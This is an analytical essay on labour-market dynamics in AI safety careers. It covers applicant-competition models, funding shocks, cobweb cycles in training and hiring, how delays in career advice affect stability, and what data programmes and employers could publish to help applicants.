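A very desirable job will attract many applicants every year, even if the field has plenty of mentors. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay (2025) models this competition first for a single applicant and then for the whole field.

The applicant is Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives $18,000 a year to charity. She is thinking of taking six months off to look for a job in AI safety. Time off costs her $50,000 a year in lost pay and career progress, so a failed search would cost her $25,000.

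Let B be this yearly cost, n the number of suitable openings a year, and q the chance that any one application succeeds. A successful application leads to a job worth U more to her each year than her present one, counting both her pay and the good she does. She discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a gain of U every year is worth U/ρ today. While Alice is searching, her expected gains build up at a rate of n·q·U/ρ a year and her costs at B a year. The search is worthwhile if the gains are larger, so the break-even chance is

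q\* = B·ρ/(n·U)

The length of the search doesn't appear in the formula, because a longer search raises the expected gains and costs in the same proportion.

With 24 openings a year and a discount rate of one-third, B·ρ/n is about $690, which matches the figure MacKinlay uses as the hurdle for each application. If the new job is worth $23,000 a year more to Alice, she breaks even with a 3% chance per application. Twelve applications would then give her about a 31% chance of an offer. A search can therefore be a reasonable gamble even if it fails more than two times out of three. Her real chance of an offer is probably lower, because whatever makes her unsuitable for one job is likely to count against her at the next.

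MacKinlay's calculation for the field as a whole leaves out Alice's lost salary but counts the donations she stops making. In the model, N applicants compete for K posts and differ in how much good they would do if hired. MacKinlay assumes that employers can see these differences perfectly and always hire the best K. Once there are more applicants than posts, each extra applicant adds one more failed search, but might also be better than someone the field would otherwise have hired. The pool is the best size when the expected improvement from one more applicant just offsets the loss from one more failed search.

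How fast the improvement from each extra applicant shrinks depends on how talent varies. If talent is thin-tailed, the best applicants are only somewhat better than other good ones. MacKinlay models this with an exponential distribution, where one more applicant adds about K·μ/N a year and μ is the good an average applicant would do. If talent is heavy-tailed, a few people are many times better than the rest, so it is worth searching much more widely. MacKinlay models this with a Fréchet distribution, whose shape parameter α is smaller when outliers are more extreme. At α = 2, the improvement shrinks only with the square root of N.

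The table shows the difference for a hypothetical field with 20 jobs, where the average applicant would do $60,000 worth of good a year.

| Applicants | Chance of a post | Yearly gain from one more applicant, thin tail | Yearly gain from one more applicant, heavy tail (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | $6,000 | $10,700 |
| 2,000 | 1% | $600 | $3,400 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | $60 | $1,100 |

A failed six-month search costs $9,000 in donations. At a discount rate of one-third, that is equivalent to $3,000 every year, so the ideal number of applicants is about 400 if talent is thin-tailed and about 2,500 if it is heavy-tailed. If 1,000 people are already applying, an adviser should discourage another applicant in the thin-tailed case and encourage them in the heavy-tailed case.

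The right choice for Alice can change in the same way. If she gets a post, the difference she makes is the gap between her and the person she displaces. In the thin-tailed case, this averages $60,000 a year regardless of the number of applicants, which is less than the $78,000 a year in pay and donations she would give up. In the heavy-tailed case, it averages about $110,000 with 200 applicants and $340,000 with 2,000, because anyone who beats that many applicants is probably exceptional.

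Nobody has measured whether ability among applicants for AI safety jobs has a thin or a heavy tail. A comment on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argues that when 300 to 500 people apply for a post, employers turn away many who are about as capable as the person they hire, and that some of them eventually give up. That would suggest a thin tail. Employers who wait months for the right person behave as if the tail were heavy. Employers could test this by comparing the later work of the people they hired with that of runners-up who found similar jobs elsewhere.

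In one heavy-tailed version of the model, the best pool for the field is about 11,600 applicants, but people keep entering until there are about 178,000. Both numbers come from made-up inputs, and neither estimates how many people apply for AI safety jobs. An earlier version gave about 30,000 and more than 400,000.

MacKinlay explains the gap between the two numbers with a simplified comparison between Alice's threshold of $690 for one application and the $18,000 a year that the field loses in donations. The $18,000 would be the right threshold only if a failed search stopped her donations for good. The model also gives each application the same chance of success as a whole search, so it greatly overstates the chance that someone who applies twelve times will find a job.

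If both costs cover one failed six-month search, Alice loses $25,000 and the field loses $9,000. An applicant who judged her chances correctly and valued the good she would do as highly as the field does would then stop searching too early. Too many people could still apply, but only if some overrate their chances, care more about having the job than this model allows, or forget that someone else would have filled the post.

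A contest model explains why hundreds of people apply for the same post year after year, but not why the post stays open, because employers in the model recognise the best applicants immediately and hire them.

### Money, governments and automation

AI safety had its own funding bust in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened that February and soon committed well over $100 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many projects lost money the fund had promised them. The boom and bust took nine months, too short a time for anyone to have completed a PhD in response. People looking for grants or jobs that winter faced a worse market because a donor had disappeared, not because a large cohort had just finished training.

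The field still depends heavily on one donor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If its share is 60%, cutting its grants by a quarter would reduce the total by 15% unless other donors gave more.

The next funding shock could be a sudden increase. In spring 2026 a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027, which would probably bring much more money into AI safety. But only 30 to 60 people worldwide were then deciding on grants in the field, and they were already passing over promising projects for lack of time. Funders were hiring quickly (Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year), but new donations could still take a long time to turn into jobs, and the people hired would then need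 supervisors.

Governments can affect the number of applicants as well as the number of jobs. Five people in the 2026 interviews linked the growing interest among experienced professionals to job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies, and to rising public concern about AI. People who lose government jobs can apply to AI safety organisations within months, so the number of applicants grows without a training lag. In 2025 the United States also ended its Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had placed graduates of many subjects in paid two-year posts at federal agencies. This closed one route into government for people who wanted to work on AI policy.

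AI may also be changing the work while people are still training for it. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, which is less time than most PhDs take. They were moving towards AI agents that could build whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors, because they noticed the AI's bad designs and told it how to improve them. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it.

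Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They expected to need more people who could choose good problems, judge results and direct AI systems.

If AI takes over tasks that juniors used to do, beginners could queue for jobs while senior posts stay open. In the demand equation, *a* would fall for junior work and rise for senior work. A student who began a PhD in 2022 to become good at running experiments could then struggle to find a job even if few others had made the same choice. In a cobweb, smaller cohorts eventually make jobs easier to get, but they wouldn't bring back junior jobs that AI had replaced.

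The evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring is mostly employers' expectations from late 2025. The low share of entry-level jobs in the June 2026 snapshot fits their forecast, but it could equally come from a lack of mentors, and data from a single date can't show that the share has fallen. The two explanations may also reinforce each other. If employers stop hiring juniors because AI can do the work, fewer people will gain the experience to become senior, and the field will have fewer mentors a few years later.

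### Applications that cost almost nothing

As with fellowships, applications for jobs can multiply while the number of people looking for work stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 50 jobs, or 20 people per job. If each person applies for five jobs, each job receives an average of 100 applications. If each person applies for 30, the average rises to 600.

AI has made it much easier to send more applications. Employers in the 2026 interviews complained about AI-written ones, including CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be believable. One recruiter phoned applicants who then couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs.

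Estimates of how long employers spend on a first look range from 30 seconds per CV, according to one interviewee, to about five minutes per candidate. For 670 applications, that comes to about six to 56 hours. A quick look is also much less reliable when most applicants are unsuitable. Suppose a screener shortlists half of the suitable applicants and 5% of the unsuitable ones. From 20 suitable and 80 unsuitable applicants, the screener would shortlist 14 people, ten of them suitable. Adding 500 unsuitable applicants would increase the shortlist to 39, still with only ten suitable people. The employer may conclude that good candidates are rare, even though the number of suitable applicants hasn't changed.

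Employers can respond by adding more tests or by hiring people they already know. One professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Long processes keep posts open and drive away people who can't wait. In a separate, smaller set of interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, personal connections were the most common way to hire generalists. An employer can therefore reject a capable outsider along with hundreds of other applicants while it keeps asking friends for suitable candidates.

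The ease of applying therefore helps explain both the large number of applications and the slow hiring. It explains less where employers have tested candidates on real work and still found few who could do it. It also can't explain the queue for fellowships, unless the same people submit most of the applications.

### Data that could separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, losing a major donor would lengthen the queue for mentors, and AI-written applications would make it look even longer. Employers and training programmes already hold most of the records needed to distinguish between the explanations. They could combine their applicant lists to count each person once, and they know when each post opened and how long it took to fill. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation if it were the only cause.

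| Data | Cobweb | Too few mentors | Contest for few places | Outside shock | Cheap applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people looking for work, per post | Rises and falls over about two training lags | High for junior posts, low for senior ones | High every year | Changes soon after a known event | Steady, while applications multiply |
| Time to fill a post | Short in a glut, long in a shortage | Long for senior posts | Short | Changes only in the affected jobs | Longer, as screening gets harder |
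| Share of each cohort in work two years after training | Lowest for large cohorts that entered during a shortage | Improves only as the number of mentors grows | Low but steady | Changes for large and small cohorts alike | Little change |
| New entrants after a crowded year | Fall, and a shortage follows one training lag later | May stay high while people queue | Stay high | Settle at a level that fits the new demand | Little change |

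## What faster or better career advice could change

Until employers and programmes combine their records, people will keep deciding whether to train for AI safety based on whatever advice they can find. Many of them want that advice to keep up with the job market, but an adviser could "update faster" in four different ways. The adviser could use fresher data, such as last month's vacancies instead of figures from two years ago, or give more weight to the newest figures. They could also account for people already in training when forecasting the job market, or steer people towards shorter training so that less changes before they finish.

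| Change | What it alters in the model | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Fresher data | The age of the demand signal | Readers who trust the data more may respond more strongly |
| More weight on the newest data | λ, the weight that entrants put on current conditions | Shrinking swings can become growing ones |
| Counting people in training | The forecast, wᵉ | A wrong count misleads every reader in the same direction |
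| Shorter training | The training lag | Entrants may lack skills that take years to learn |

Putting more weight on the newest data is the riskiest change. Entrants who average over past conditions can stabilise a market that would be destabilised by naive entrants, who assume current conditions will last. An adviser who rewrites a list of priorities after every good or bad month pushes readers towards that assumption, even if every figure is accurate.

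### How delay limits a safe response

In the two-equation model, a longer training lag makes the swings slower but no larger, because each cohort replaces the one before. Researchers stay for decades, so a more realistic model lets each year's entrants join the people already there:

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x is the workforce's deviation from balance, so x = −100 means the field is 100 people short, and x′ is how fast the deviation changes. The total delay, τ, is the age of the advice plus the time in training, and k is the strength of the response per year. If k is 0.2, a shortage of 100 people brings in 20 extra people a year, who arrive τ years later. Extra people keep arriving for τ years after the shortage ends, because they decided to enter while it lasted.

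The swings die out only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, a condition that *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) calls sharp. At this limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, as in the wave x(t) = cos(ωt). For this wave, the left side of the equation is −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). They match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2. One full wave takes 2π/ω, which is four times the delay, as in Larson's rule for hogs.

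With five years of training and two-year-old advice, the total delay τ is seven years and k must stay below 0.22. Fresh advice raises the limit to 0.31. For a route with a total delay of nine months, the limit is 2.1. If kτ is also at or below a lower threshold of 1/e (about 0.37), the workforce returns to balance without overshooting. *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (2026) reviews results that use both thresholds.

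The table shows the size of each swing relative to the one before, once the pattern has settled.

| Strength of response (k) | PhD, two-year-old advice | PhD, fresh advice | Nine-month route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 | No swings |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.71 | No swings |
| 0.40 | 2.07 | 1.38 | No swings |

At k = 0.25, fresh advice makes the swings shrink instead of grow. At k = 0.40 they grow either way, because the PhD accounts for five of the seven years of delay. Fresh advice removes only the other two years, which raises the limit on k by 40%. The nine-month route raises it more than ninefold. The gain from fresh advice is also easy to lose, because the swings become larger than they were with the old advice if readers trust the new advice enough to respond over 40% more strongly.

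Nobody has measured k for AI safety, so the table can compare changes but can't predict a cycle. Nor can everyone take a nine-month route, since research leads may need the longer training. But the field can tolerate a slow route if enough people use a quick one. Suppose experienced people move in or out almost at once with strength a:

x′(t) = −a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

If quick movers respond at least as strongly as late arrivals (a ≥ k), the swings die out however long the PhD takes. At the peak of a growing swing, the deviation is larger than it was τ years earlier, so the quick movers pull the workforce back harder than the late arrivals push it away. This requires quick movers to leave in a glut as readily as they enter in a shortage, and many people in AI safety may be unwilling to leave.

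### Why old counts of trainees can beat fresh vacancy data

Now suppose that entrants subtract the people already in training before they respond. If the field is 100 people short and 70 more people than usual are in training, they respond to a shortage of 30. Let y be the workforce's deviation from balance plus the number of extra people in training. A new student changes y on the first day of the course instead of five years later, so

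y′(t) = −k·y(t−δ)

where δ is only the age of the data. The training lag has dropped out of the equation. With data two years old, k can be as high as 0.79 before the swings persist. Completely fresh vacancy data that leave out trainees allow only 0.31. For people considering a PhD, an old count of trainees is therefore worth more than this morning's job board.

The result assumes that demand holds steady and that everyone in training finishes and takes a job in the field. If only 60% do, the adviser should count each trainee as 0.6 of a person. The result also assumes that all entrants use the count, although even a forward-looking minority would help.

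### The trouble with small numbers

Most AI safety subfields hire too few people for monthly or quarterly updates to mean much. Suppose a subfield averages 12 hires a year, or three a quarter, and each hire happens independently. By chance, about one quarter in five will have no more than one hire, and nearly as many will have five or more. An adviser who reported on each quarter would announce a slump or a boom almost 40% of the time, even though the average rate had not changed. Even in yearly totals, a real rise from 12 hires to 15 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

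Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but makes the information older. The data in a twelve-month average are about six months old on average. For a five-year PhD, those six months lower the limit on k only from 0.31 to 0.29. For the nine-month route, they lower it more, from 2.1 to about 1.3, though that limit is still generous. Advisers can therefore use averages over a year or two for PhDs with little effect on the limit, but they have more reason to use recent figures for fellowships.

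### From "talent gaps" to particular jobs

In *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, 80,000 Hours explains the cobweb model, following a textbook by the Harvard economist George Borjas, who attributes the cycle to students who don't take enough account of past wages. 80,000 Hours recommends averaging a profession's past earnings, adjusted for inflation. It also quotes Borjas's view that the evidence strongly supports cobwebs in many professions, which is more confident than the later work on engineers justifies.

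Averaging past pay over whole cycles makes a student's forecast more accurate but doesn't remove the error. Suppose r is 0.8 and pay is $5,000 above balance when a student enrols. If everyone else is naive, pay will be $4,000 below balance when the student graduates. A naive student's forecast will be wrong by $9,000, and an averaging student's by $4,000. To do better, a student would have to know how many other people had enrolled. AI safety also has little past pay data to average.

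80,000 Hours' best-known message about shortages came from *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which was aimed at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The message confused readers, which 80,000 Hours called "partly our fault" in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018). That article explained that a field usually lacks people with specific skills and is rarely short of talent in general.

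The correction came too late for some job seekers. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in 2019, describes 20 applications in 12 months without an offer. Its writer had heard so much about talent constraints that a capable person seemed likely to find work, and would have explored other careers earlier if the competition had been clearer. 80,000 Hours added a warning to its 2015 article in April 2019. In August 2021 it added another notice that the balance between funding and people had changed. Someone who began a five-year PhD in 2016 because of the original message would have finished at about the time of the second notice.

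In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but now planned to do more headhunting and outreach for AI jobs and very little research on careers in other areas. The announcement originally referred to AGI arriving by 2030. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. A student who turned down a PhD place in 2025 because it would finish in 2031 might have accepted it after the change. When thousands of people follow one adviser, a revision like this can move many of them in the same direction at once.

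The advice has also become more specific. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described whom they expected to hire and how people could prepare. They repeatedly mentioned programmes such as BlueDot's courses and several fellowships. In *Building the field of AI safety*, Gertler (2026) recommends fieldbuilding (developing talent and infrastructure for other people's work) because so many qualified people pursue direct work that some promising fieldbuilding posts are hard to fill. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused paths, including security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking.

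In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that many organisations named operations as their biggest bottleneck. He also saw great need for people in communications and policy, and thought people could move into such work within a couple of months. Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should bet on the earliest date. A new graduate has less influence today than a senior official, and so has more reason to prepare for the later dates.

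Pointing people towards quick routes and neglected jobs should make a cobweb less likely, since it shortens the delay and spreads entrants out. But a list of neglected jobs goes out of date as readers act on it, and they can't tell from the list alone how many others already have. The general call for more people also still draws criticism. In February 2026, a commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* saw a mismatch between telling people the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for even half of the good candidates.

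### Do people change course when they learn more?

Better advice affects the cycle only if people act on it. Wiswall and Zafar tested this in *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2011) with 488 undergraduates at New York University. The students estimated what graduates in different subjects earned, what they themselves would earn in each subject, and how likely they were to graduate in it. They then saw the true average earnings and answered the questions about themselves again.

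Many students had been badly wrong about average earnings. On average, they overestimated the pay of women with degrees in economics or business by 31%, and that of men by 17%. Students who had been too optimistic tended to lower their forecasts of their own pay, but only by about 0.08% for each 1% error about average earnings.

Their choice of subject moved even less. Comparing one student with another suggests that a 1% rise in expected pay, relative to the humanities, raises the odds of choosing a subject by 1.6%. But students who enjoy a subject also tend to expect it to pay well. When Wiswall and Zafar compared each student's answers before and after the information, the effect fell to about 0.15% and was not statistically significant. The effect was nearly twice as large among first- and second-year students. Tastes mattered far more than money, so pay information alone probably wouldn't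 send large numbers of students into or out of a field. The students still seemed to benefit from it. Wiswall and Zafar valued the average improvement in their expected choices as equivalent to at least $3,665 a year in income.

Even career information that surprises doctoral students may reach them too late. Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj (2021), in *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers*, surveyed 1,330 people at 54 leading American chemistry departments. Only a third were roughly right about how many graduates of their own programme became tenure-track professors at research universities, and the rest were too optimistic. Most of them could not easily have checked, because 70% of departments had published no placement information.

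Ganguli and colleagues sent a random group of these students a link to past placements by department. A year later, those students had lowered their estimates of their own chances, especially if they had started out very optimistic, but they also found an academic career more attractive than before. After four years, they were no less likely than the others to have taken a postdoc. They may have enjoyed research too much to leave, needed a visa, or already invested too many years. The same figures might have had more effect if the students had seen them before applying for a PhD.

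Job seekers who can switch easily respond to crowding. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) describes three experiments on a large online job platform that varied whether people saw how many others had applied for a vacancy. Those who saw the numbers shifted modestly towards vacancies with few applicants. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports that such experiments raised applications to these vacancies by between 0.9% and 6.4%. The direction is encouraging, because people could instead have taken a large number of applicants as a sign of a good job. Seeing the numbers also led people to send more applications overall, which might be a burden for an employer that has received 670.

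A trial with about 92,000 unemployed people in Denmark found that job-search advice can stop helping when too many people receive it. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave job seekers information about local vacancies, suggestions of related occupations, or both, and varied the share of people advised in each region. Where fewer than half received advice, either kind raised recipients' earnings and working hours by 8.5 to 9.5% over the following year. The researchers' short summary for IZA World of Labor reports a smaller gain, just over 5%. Where more than three-quarters received advice, recipients did no better than people without it, because they were competing with one another for the same jobs.

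The Danish job seekers didn't have to train first, and they ran into this crowding within a year. If an AI safety adviser sends too many readers into a neglected subfield that requires a PhD, the first of them won't find out for about six years. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice mainly to the people it helps most and limiting how many receive it. One-to-one advisers can do this more easily than a website, which gives every visitor the same list.

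### What programmes and employers could publish

Trainee counts by subfield would fill the largest gap. Suppose an adviser expects 100 openings in a subfield over the next five years, and 120 people are already training for it. If 60% of trainees usually take jobs there, they will fill 72 of the openings, and the adviser could tell readers that the subfield needs 28 more people rather than 100. The adviser would still have to update the figure as readers committed to the subfield, because otherwise 300 of them might try to fill those 28 openings.

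MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* offers a possible set of categories in the seven tracks of its winter 2027 fellowship: empirical research, theory, governance, strategy, biosecurity, systems security, and founding and fieldbuilding. Programmes would need to split the empirical track, because it combines interpretability with evaluations, AI control and other subfields that may have very different job markets. Some mentors also appear in more than one track, so programmes would have to count each fellow only once.

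Fellowships could produce such counts from their own enrolment lists. PhD students are harder to count because they are scattered across universities and can change topic, but their count matters most. A yearly survey of supervisors would be enough, since it matters little how old the count is. Because funders, programmes and employers decide how many people to train, they need the counts as much as applicants do.

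Programmes could also publish how many people applied, how many they accepted, and how many were in paid safety work two years after finishing. The first two figures would show the odds of getting in, which success rates leave out. The success rates would be noisy, because if 70% of fellows find work on average, a programme with 20 fellows could easily report 60% one year and 80% the next. Programmes might also start to favour people who would have found jobs anyway, to protect their figures. Reporting several years together would reduce the noise, and describing fellows' earlier experience would make such selection easier to spot.

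Regular employer surveys would show the demand for workers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the only available sources on many questions are outdated or unreliable. Existing surveys mostly cover what kind of person employers want. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, for instance, hiring managers said they wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. This gives beginners some idea of how to prepare, but not of how many such jobs exist.

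A more useful survey would ask each organisation every year how many people it hired at each level, how many posts stayed open for more than six months, and how many people it expected to hire next year. Advisers could then compare last year's expectations with actual hiring to judge how far to trust the new ones. Employers have some reason to exaggerate their hiring plans, since a large applicant pool hurts unsuccessful applicants more than it hurts employers. They are also likely to miss turning points, as the forecasters of faculty shortages did. Counts of past hires are safer to rely on than these expectations. A yearly form would also take little of senior staff's time, which is scarce in this field.

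### Decisions that people can reverse

People can also protect themselves by committing in stages. Someone might take a short course, try a project for a few weeks, do a fellowship, and only then consider a PhD. BlueDot's introductory course, for example, is free and takes 30 hours. At each stage, people learn more about the job market and about how good they are at the work. They need both, because, as a participant in the National Research Council workshop pointed out, accurate figures on average prospects don't help people who greatly overrate themselves.

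Stages can continue within a PhD. If students and supervisors seriously reconsider after two years whether the student should stay, a decision to stay will rest on information that is three years old at graduation instead of five. In the delay equation, that would raise the limit on k from 0.31 to 0.52 if everyone were equally willing to leave. The real gain would be smaller because, as the chemistry students showed, students won't all be equally willing. Universities could help by awarding a master's degree to those who leave, and employers could help by not treating an unfinished PhD as a failure.

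Too many stages can slow people down, because each application can add months of waiting. Unpaid stages also favor people with savings. A strong candidate with relevant experience should probably skip most stages and apply for jobs.

Transferable skills limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. An engineer who can run large experiments, or a policy specialist who knows how a government ministry works, can leave during a glut and return during a shortage. The National Research Council workshop noted that industrial scientists often move between projects in different fields, whereas academics are rarely hired outside the field they trained in. A PhD student could therefore choose methods that other employers use, even for an unusual research question. In his conversation with Qureshi, Todd recommended skills that will be hard to automate fully with AI or that make AI systems more useful, such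 as management, social skills and judgement in messy situations.

Versatility has a drawback, because some of the most valuable work needs deep knowledge that no other employer wants. The few theorists who study ideal agents, for instance, would be a poor source of general-purpose engineers. People whose skills transfer easily to AI companies may also speed up the technology that worries safety researchers. 80,000 Hours itself gives work at an AI company as an example of a job where people can accidentally do a lot of harm.

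### Whether to keep recruiting widely

It would be a mistake for advisers to respond to the crowding by no longer encouraging people to enter any part of AI safety. Governance, security, fieldbuilding and technical research have different shortages, and a general message that the field is full would repeat the error of the "talent gap" message in reverse. If it put off people who were about to start PhDs, the field would have fewer researchers in the early 2030s, whatever demand was like by then.

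In MacKinlay's heavy-tailed case, a large pool also helps employers find the few exceptional candidates, whom advisers can't reliably identify in advance. Gertler adds that an hour of good fieldbuilding can enable many hours of direct work by others. If new donations arrive, organisations will also need people who are ready to start, because they can't train research managers quickly.

The people who don't get jobs lose time, income and sometimes confidence in this search, and those who feel misled may warn others away. An honest invitation would therefore include the odds of getting a job, a list of the posts that are hard to fill, and advice on what to do if the search fails. Some good candidates would stay away, but the experiments suggest that most people with a strong interest in the work would still try.

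Advisers can recruit much more freely for short commitments than for long ones, because people who change their minds have spent less time. If 300 people take a 30-hour course and then decide against AI safety, they have spent a total of 9,000 hours, about as much as one person spends on a five-year PhD.
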